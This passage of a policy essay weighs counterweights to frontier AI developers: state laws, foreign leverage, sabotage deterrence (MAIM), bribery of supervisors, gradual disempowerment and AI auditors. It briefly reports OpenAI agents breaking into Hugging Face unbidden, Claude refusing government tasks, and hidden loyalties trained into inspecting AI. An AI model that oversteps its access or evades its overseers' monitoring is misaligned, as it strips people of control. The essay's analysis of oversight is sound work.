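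But this compromise depends on the number of suppliers. If the government has five to choose from, one company's refusal is legitimate but achieves little. If only one company can do the job, its refusal could stop the policy altogether, and the objection that nobody elected it becomes much stronger. A law that set limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would avoid both problems, because it would bind every supplier and voters could remove the legislators who passed it. A company's refusal is most useful for alerting legislators to a gap in the law.

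### States against Washington

Governments also restrain one another. In the United States, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so states have written their own. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

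California and New York both adopted weaker rules for developers than their legislatures first passed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to $1 million and $3 million, and the ban was removed.

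Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill.
- **December 2025.** Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.
- **June 2026.** Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

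An executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to erase state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can do so. Congress can override these laws, but the patchwork of state laws was still in place after the November 2026 midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election results won't end the patchwork but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

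Developers reasonably complain about having to follow many different rulebooks, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and technical staff that no state can match. A federal law with serious penalties could restrain developers far better than a $1 million fine. But GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft as overriding state laws on AI development, which would include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the laws that matter most for catastrophic risk. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would last long enough for a developer that produces a new model every four months to build nine.

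Separate state laws also make lobbying less worthwhile, much as a public interest group does when it sits in on a regulator's negotiations. Suppose a developer uses the same safety procedures everywhere, so a strict law costs it 10 in total whether one state passes it or several do, and winning over one legislature costs 6. If four states are considering such a law, the developer would have to spend 24 to save 10. A federal override would stop all four at once, and the developer would gain from paying anything less than 10 to get it.

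States therefore have the most influence while Congress does nothing, and the threat of more state laws gives developers a reason to accept a federal law. Congress could preserve that pressure by overriding state laws only where an equally strict or stricter federal rule is already in force.

### Countries that use AI but do not build it

Most countries have no frontier developer, but they can restrict foreign developers' access to customers within their borders. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the sexualised images that had brought Apple into conflict with xAI. Both restored access within weeks, after X promised or introduced further safeguards. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month while the company added privacy notices and an age check.

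A country's leverage over a developer is limited to what the developer would lose by leaving. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 5 a year in a country, and the government demands a precaution that costs 8 a year. The developer will leave. If three such countries make the same demand and one change satisfies them all, leaving all three would cost 15 a year, so the developer will comply. It may then make the change everywhere, because a single version is cheaper to maintain. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect".

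The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. From August 2026, it lets the European Commission fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, around 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

Losing access to a model also hurts the country, and the harm grows as its hospitals and businesses come to depend on the model. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. The developer's home government may also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

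The leverage is also weakest during internal testing, when the danger may be greatest. A government can make safety a condition of selling a model to its citizens, but it has little to withhold from a company testing a model in its own laboratory in California. The Netherlands is an exception, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. So far, though, the Dutch government has mainly restricted sales of the machines to China, under American pressure, and has not used them to influence American developers.

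### Deterrence by sabotage

States that build frontier AI may restrain each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that no great power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. The rival might succeed and become unbeatable, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives other states a reason to sabotage the project.

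Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state threatened by a rival's bid for AI dominance could begin by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, attack power supplies or computers, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by making such a bid. They think something like MAIM already exists, and they want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

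A rival state's interests are unusually well matched to the danger, because it would be among the victims. Most of the counterweights in earlier sections care about their own money and might ignore a disaster that harms strangers.

For the threat of attack to deter a bid for dominance, rivals must be able to see the bid, and the state making it must believe that they can and will stop it. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Rivals have a 90% chance of noticing it, a 90% chance of deciding to attack if they do, and a 90% chance of stopping it if they attack. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The project still has about a 27% chance of success, so its expected value is 27, more than its cost of 20. The threat deters only if the combined chance is above 80%. Repeated attacks or a threat to destroy more than the project would strengthen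 the threat, but both bring the two sides closer to war.

Deterrence also requires restraint from the state making the threat. If that state would sabotage its rival's data centres anyway, the rival gains nothing by holding back. And if it is secretly making its own bid, the rival would be foolish to stop.

Each of these requirements is open to doubt. Spies can photograph a data centre but cannot easily tell whether the model inside it is close to superintelligence, or whether a new algorithm has made a smaller data centre sufficient. OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand what their agents were doing on the company's own systems, and a foreign intelligence service would normally see less.

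It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligent AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clearer red line. AI improves in small steps, and every developer uses current models to help build the next ones. A state that attacks early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product, while one that waits for certainty may act too late. Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear powers have often left their red lines vague and that an uncertain threat can still make a rival cautious, though a vague line makes it easier for a nervous government to attack by mistake.

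The nuclear comparison is weakest on credibility. In the Cold War, a state threatened to retaliate after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on secret intelligence, against a country that might have nuclear weapons. Past attacks also suggest that the effects of sabotage may be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme.

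Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may describe how frightened governments would behave, but relying on it is dangerous. Inspections are probably its most useful part, because a state that can check what its rival is doing has less reason to attack on a guess. Even a stable version would do nothing about ordinary accidents or misuse, because these do not threaten the balance between states.

### AI as a fourth centre of power

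*The Digital Gorilla*, a paper from February 2026, proposes counting AI systems themselves as a fourth centre of power in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It treats AI as a power that the other three must balance, much as the branches of a government balance one another.

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, so an account of only the company's intentions would leave out the cause of the incident. Treating the agents as an actor leads to practical questions about what they can reach, what they tend to do when nobody is watching and who can stop them. It also draws attention to power that builds up without anyone deciding to grant it, for example when officials approve an AI system's recommendations so routinely that they could no longer do the work without it.

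Madison's method of balancing power does not transfer well to AI systems. Giving an AI system the means to resist people would create the danger that most safety researchers want to avoid. The usual penalties do not work either, since a court cannot fine a model that owns nothing, and dismissal is no threat unless the model cares about continuing. People can limit the system's access, monitor it and switch it off, but this is closer to control than to a balance of power.

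The four centres also overlap. A handful of companies own the leading models, decide how to train them and collect the revenue. Counting Claude and Anthropic as separate powers could suggest that they restrain each other, when in most respects Claude adds to Anthropic's power. It could also help a developer facing a lawsuit avoid liability by blaming the model as an independent actor. Cyber insurance already has a similar gap for agents that act on their own.

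Employment law offers a way to keep the advantages without letting the developer escape liability. An employee is an actor with intentions the employer may not share, yet the employer usually has to pay for harm the employee does at work. Courts could treat AI agents similarly, which would give developers good reason to study how their agents behave. The D.C. Circuit did something like this in the Pentagon case. When Claude refused tasks from government users, the majority held Anthropic responsible because it had trained Claude to refuse, and did not ask whether the refusal was Claude's own decision.

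## How counterweights are bought off or lose their hold

A company that fears exposure can pay the person who would expose it. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) gave economists their standard model of such deals. In the model, an owner hires a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing, and he can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the proof would cost the worker money, the worker will offer the supervisor some of that money to say he found nothing. To prevent the bribe, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it.

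### The price of silence

The target in the first section's example gains 10 from skipping a safety test and has a 30% chance of losing 50 through exposure. Its expected loss is 15, so it runs the test. But the counterweight gets only 4 from exposing the target and spends 1 on the complaint, for a net gain of 3. The target can therefore buy its silence for slightly more than 3, and has to pay only if the counterweight finds out. Skipping the test now costs the target about 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average instead of 15, so it skips the test.

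Suppose a legislature offers a reward that raises the counterweight's benefit from 4 to 15. The target must then pay 14 for silence, and the shortcut costs it 4.2 on average, still less than the 10 it gains. If three employees know about the shortcut and any of them could claim the reward, the target has to pay each of them 14, because one could collect the full 15 while the other two kept quiet.

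| Who could expose the shortcut | Price of silence | Average cost of the shortcut | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterweight that refuses all bribes | None | 15 | No |
| One counterweight with a benefit of 4 | 3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One counterweight with a reward of 15 | 14 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Three insiders, each able to claim 15 | 42 | 12.6 | No |

If *n* people know, the reward is *r* and reporting costs *c*, bribery no longer rescues the shortcut when

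*qn*(*r* − *c*) > *G*.

(This holds while buying everyone costs less than *L*. A fourth insider would raise the bill to 56, and the target would do better to accept the loss of 50.)

With a single insider, the reward must be above 34.3 to deter the target. With three insiders, 12.2 is enough, and the state has to pay only the first to report. So making sure that several people know may be cheaper than offering one person a large reward. For example, a law could require three employees to sign the record of every safety test. Smaller rewards are also safer, because a real employee, unlike Tirole's supervisor, might forge evidence for a large enough reward.

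The figures assume that nobody else can expose the shortcut, that the reward is certain, and that either all three insiders learn of the shortcut or none does. They also assume that the target makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a lone counterweight instead bargained its way to the midpoint between the 3 it needs and the 50 the target could lose, it would get 26.5. The shortcut would then cost the target about 8 on average, still too little to deter it.

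A target can also pay a counterweight not to look for problems, which can be cheaper than paying after it has found one. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers both kinds of payment. If a counterweight has a 30% chance of gaining 3 from a search that costs 0.5, its expected net gain is 0.4. The target can therefore prevent the search by paying 0.4, and the counterweight can later say truthfully that it knew of no problem.

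Both sides must also keep their word, and no court will enforce a bribe. An employee could take 14 from the company and then claim 15 from the state. Yearly payments that continue only while the recipient stays quiet avoid this problem, and they are often legal. A consulting contract can work this way without anyone mentioning silence, as Enron's did with Arthur Andersen, and so can continued access to a developer's models. After a few years the recipient may sincerely come to share the company's view, and buying off has then become capture.

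### Splitting the supervisors

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) found that dividing tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can make it easier to prevent collusion with the company they regulate. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that this is because a regulator who knows only part of what the company is hiding makes a less efficient deal with it.

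In an invented example, a developer wants to hide a fault in its model. Hiding it is worth 10 to the developer if its security is also weak, and 4 if its security is sound. A regulator that inspects both the model and the security can demand a bribe of 10 when security is weak, so the government has to offer more than 10 for an honest report. A regulator that inspects only the model doesn't know which value applies. If it wants to be sure the developer will agree, it can ask for no more than 4, so a reward of 5 keeps it honest.

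Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators playing safe in this way. If the developer's security is equally likely to be weak or sound, a regulator that gambles by demanding 10 gets it half the time. Otherwise, it reports the fault and collects the reward of 5. The gamble yields 7.5 on average, more than the 5 for honest reporting, so the government again has to offer more than 10.

Hiriart and her co-authors study a different division, between the official who inspects a company before an accident and the one who investigates afterwards. Both can take bribes. In their model, large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide, so an official who does both jobs can hide bribes more easily by spreading them over more occasions. He also has no reason to expose a bribe he took himself. A separate investigator can uncover both the company's carelessness and the inspector's corruption.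 Hiriart and her co-authors find that separating the two jobs makes capture easier to prevent and makes it worthwhile to investigate more accidents.

For many years, Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated crashes. Worries about its independence grew until the government gave accident investigations to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

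AI developers have not separated the job of reviewing models from the job of investigating accidents. METR examined the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI and is now one of the company's embedded evaluators, so it needs OpenAI's permission to stay. If a model that METR has reviewed causes an accident, someone else should investigate.

Adding officials can also make corruption worse. Hiriart and colleagues cite a model by Shleifer and Vishny (1993) in which several officials each set their own bribe and together demand too much, a result they find most convincing where institutions are weak. Having several officials who can each expose a shortcut makes it riskier to take, but several who can each refuse a permit can extort money even from a company that has done nothing wrong. It is therefore safer to give many people the power to inspect and publish than the power to block.

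### Who loses if the target slows down?

Several counterweights are better than one only if they don't all stay quiet for the same reason. Suppose four of them each have a 50% chance of opposing a reckless release. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them opposes it is about 6%. Now suppose all four hold shares in the developer and stay quiet only when the share price is rising, which is half the time. Each still opposes the release half the time, but the chance that none of them does is now 50%, and adding a fifth shareholder who behaves the same way would not reduce it.

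One way to detect such a shared dependence is to ask who would lose if the target slowed down. These are plausible answers for a six-month pause by a frontier AI developer:

| Possible counterweight | What it would lose | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud supplier that owns part of the developer | Sales and some of the value of its shares | A lower risk that an accident ruins the developer |
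| Employee with shares | Some of her savings | The same, and more time to do the work properly |
| State that taxes the developer | Revenue | A lower risk of an expensive emergency |
| Government competing with a foreign power | Part of its lead | Time to check the models it relies on |
| Outside insurer | Perhaps some premiums | Fewer claims |
| Author suing over a copied book | Little, if the developer can still pay | Little |

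A cloud supplier, an engineer, a state treasury and a defence ministry all do better when a developer grows quickly, so a single boom could keep all four from restraining it. The insurer is more independent, though only if the developer doesn't own it. The author is also independent, but that isn't enough without the power to cause a pause.

A counterweight that would lose money from a pause may still favour one if a disaster would cost it more. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and asset managers have trillions invested in frontier AI but also own nearly every other large company. A fund that would lose 2% of its assets in a pause and half in a disaster should favour the pause if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than four percentage points. An investor that owns only the developer might lose 20% in a pause. Even if a disaster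 would wipe out its whole investment, the pause would have to lower the chance of disaster by more than twenty points to be worthwhile. Big, diversified funds are therefore better candidates for restraining developers than specialised technology investors, if their managers look beyond the next quarter's returns.

Counterweights can also fail together when they rely on the same information. An insurer, a pension fund and a state official may have different interests but use the same evaluator's report. If the developer has removed the most worrying evidence from that report, all three will underestimate the risk.

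### When nobody needs people

A counterweight that has been bought off still has the power to restrain others but chooses not to use it, whereas automation can remove that power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Fisher makes a related argument in *Liberty by Design* (2025) about dictators, who have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. The combined argument has five premises.

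1. *People have influence partly because others need them.* Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish deliberate influence, such as voting or boycotting a company, from the influence people have because economies and states run on their work. By their figures, payments for labour make up around 60% of American GDP. Even murderous rulers have needed their subjects. Fisher's example is the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's people, crippled their own ability to fight and lost to a Vietnamese invasion. But being needed has often protected people badly: slave owners needed their slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies dependent on human labour have committed genocide. They reply that the dependence still set a limit, because a system that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

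2. *AI can replace people in most of the work that makes them necessary.* Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI may be able to do the new work as well. Some jobs will probably survive because customers prefer a person, but these may not give workers much power. A government can ignore a strike by hairdressers more easily than one by soldiers or power engineers.

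3. *Competition will force organisations to replace them.* A company that waits for people to approve its decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the change. Legislatures can resist, for instance by requiring a human officer to command every armed unit or human jurors to decide every criminal trial. Such a law binds every competitor inside the country but not a foreign army or intelligence service. The premise is therefore strongest for soldiers and spies, whose refusal may matter most.

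4. *Refusal stops working once nobody needs the people who refuse.* Suppose a state raises 80 of its 100 in revenue from workers. If a quarter of them strike, it loses 20% of its income. If AI companies later pay 190 out of 200 and workers pay 10, the same strike costs it just over 1%. The main objection is that votes do not depend on usefulness. Governments court pensioners, who no longer work, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. But elections matter only if the loser leaves office. When a president refuses to go, soldiers and officials decide whether he can stay, and machines that obey him would take that decision away from them. (Human soldiers are not a reliable safeguard either, as the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 showed.)

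5. *Losses in one area cause losses in others.* Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them automate further. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Roland, that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

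Events in 2026 support part of Jedlička's objection. AI company employees petitioned for a slowdown, and nonprofits asked a court to freeze new models, well before AI had made most people's work unnecessary. However, Jedlička does not claim that such reactions will help. People act on what they believe is coming, and depositors who wrongly expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. Fear of AI could similarly produce serious conflict before the technology does. People who resist also need power, and they have more of it while employers and governments still depend on them.

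Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose its influence permanently and might even die out. That outcome would require all five premises to hold in a strong form and every attempt to interrupt the process to fail. Much weaker assumptions are enough to conclude that as organisations depend on fewer people, strikes and refusals restrain them less, even if elections and courts survive.

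A state may also come to depend on a different group instead of on no one. In the tax example, the state no longer has to satisfy its workers, but it must satisfy the AI companies that pay 95% of its revenue. Those companies could then have the kind of hold over a government that Parliament had over William III because it controlled taxes.

### Using AI to check AI

AI can also help the people who do the checking, by lowering the cost. In the first section's example, a counterweight stopped looking when the cost of looking rose from 1 to 5, because exposure was worth only 4 to it. Suppose a lawsuit gives a small campaign group two million pages of a developer's records. If lawyers charge $100 an hour and read fifty pages in that time, reading everything would cost the group $4 million. An AI system that reads a page for one cent would cost $20,000, and the lawyers could concentrate on the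 few hundred pages it picked out.

Fisher wants Congress and the courts to do this on a much larger scale. Since 1978, inspectors general inside American federal agencies have reported wrongdoing to Congress, but the executive has a large part in appointing and managing them. Congress could run AI inspectors itself, and they could follow everything the executive's AI agents did. *Liberty by Design* sets out what this would require:

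- Members of Congress would have models as capable as the executive's, and Congress as a whole would have as much computing power.
- The inspectors would see every instruction the government's agents received, every answer they gave and the reasoning they recorded.
- Congress could quickly stop paying for the agents' computing. If AI made government ten times faster, a month's delay would be like ten months today.
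- Auditors would examine how developers had trained the inspecting AI, in case someone had hidden a loyalty in it, and systems from several developers would check one another.

Even if these demanding conditions were met, legislators would still need a motive to act. AI makes it easier to scrutinise the executive, but it does not give a legislator from the president's party a reason to do so. The power to stop payments also works best while the executive rents its computers. A government that owned its data centres and had already paid for the electricity might carry on for months after payments stopped.

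A developer under scrutiny can use AI too. It could produce far more records, or have a model write them so that nothing looks suspicious. A campaign group would then gain little from reading a thousand times faster. Fisher recommends open models that citizens can inspect and use, but accepts that they should be weaker than the best private ones, because criminals could use them too. Small groups would therefore still be at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than if they had to read everything themselves.

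Using several AI checkers raises the problem of shared dependence again. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of violations will escape both. If half of each checker's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because their developers used similar training methods, about 5% will escape both. A third checker with the same blind spot would hardly help.

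Fisher suggests that an AI auditor could examine all of a developer's records, report any violation and keep no memory of the rest. The developer could then open its records without revealing trade secrets to rivals. But outsiders could not check the evidence behind a clean report, so they would have to trust the auditor completely. A person or organisation with something to lose should therefore answer for the auditor's work.

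An AI system might also refuse orders. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Fisher worries that a perfectly obedient machine would not do the same, and wants the law to require government AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers must. This would replace some of the restraint that automation removes, but only as long as no single official or company could secretly retrain the system to obey.

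### Levers that come too late

Rosenbacke and colleagues define a person as having control only while they can still change the outcome. Fines, damages and whistleblower rewards come after the harm, so they can prevent it only by deterring the target. That works only if the target expects that someone will be able to punish it afterwards.

Suppose the shortcut with an expected loss of 15 also has a 60% chance of putting the target beyond the reach of any court, either because the target has become too powerful or because the disaster has left courts unable to act. The expected loss falls to 6, and the shortcut is worth taking. A ruler planning a coup makes a similar calculation, since the penalty for treason is severe but a ruler who succeeds will control the prosecutors.

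When nobody can undo the harm, the counterweight has to notice the danger, decide what to do and put its decision into effect before the harm becomes permanent. If this takes ten weeks and the harm is permanent after eight, a larger penalty will not speed up the steps. At OpenAI, it took two months just to notice the agents' traffic and understand what it meant.

One remedy is to make the target wait until the checks are complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the doubts that build up when a developer starts a new generation of models before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last one. They want each developer to announce in advance which tests and incident reviews it must finish before its next major step. They also want every AI agent to have a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it.

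Stock exchanges use a similar rule when they halt trading after prices move by a set amount. They choose the amount while markets are calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Under such rules, a slow or undecided counterweight delays the developer instead of leaving the public exposed. As with whistleblower rewards, someone independent would have to set the tests. Waiting also has drawbacks, so it makes most sense before irreversible steps, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download.

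Gradual disempowerment has no obvious point at which to stop it. Each decision to automate an office may be sensible, and a company can reverse any one of them. But after thousands of such decisions, there may be nobody left with the skill or power to reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how much influence people have lost. A government could track the share of its revenue that comes from people's earnings, or count how many people would have to cooperate before an unlawful order took effect. It would need to set limits on these figures while citizens could still force it to obey them.

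Fisher argues that people must establish which AI systems they can trust while humans still do enough of the work of building them to notice problems. After that, people would have to judge each new system's safety by relying on an earlier one they had never been able to check.
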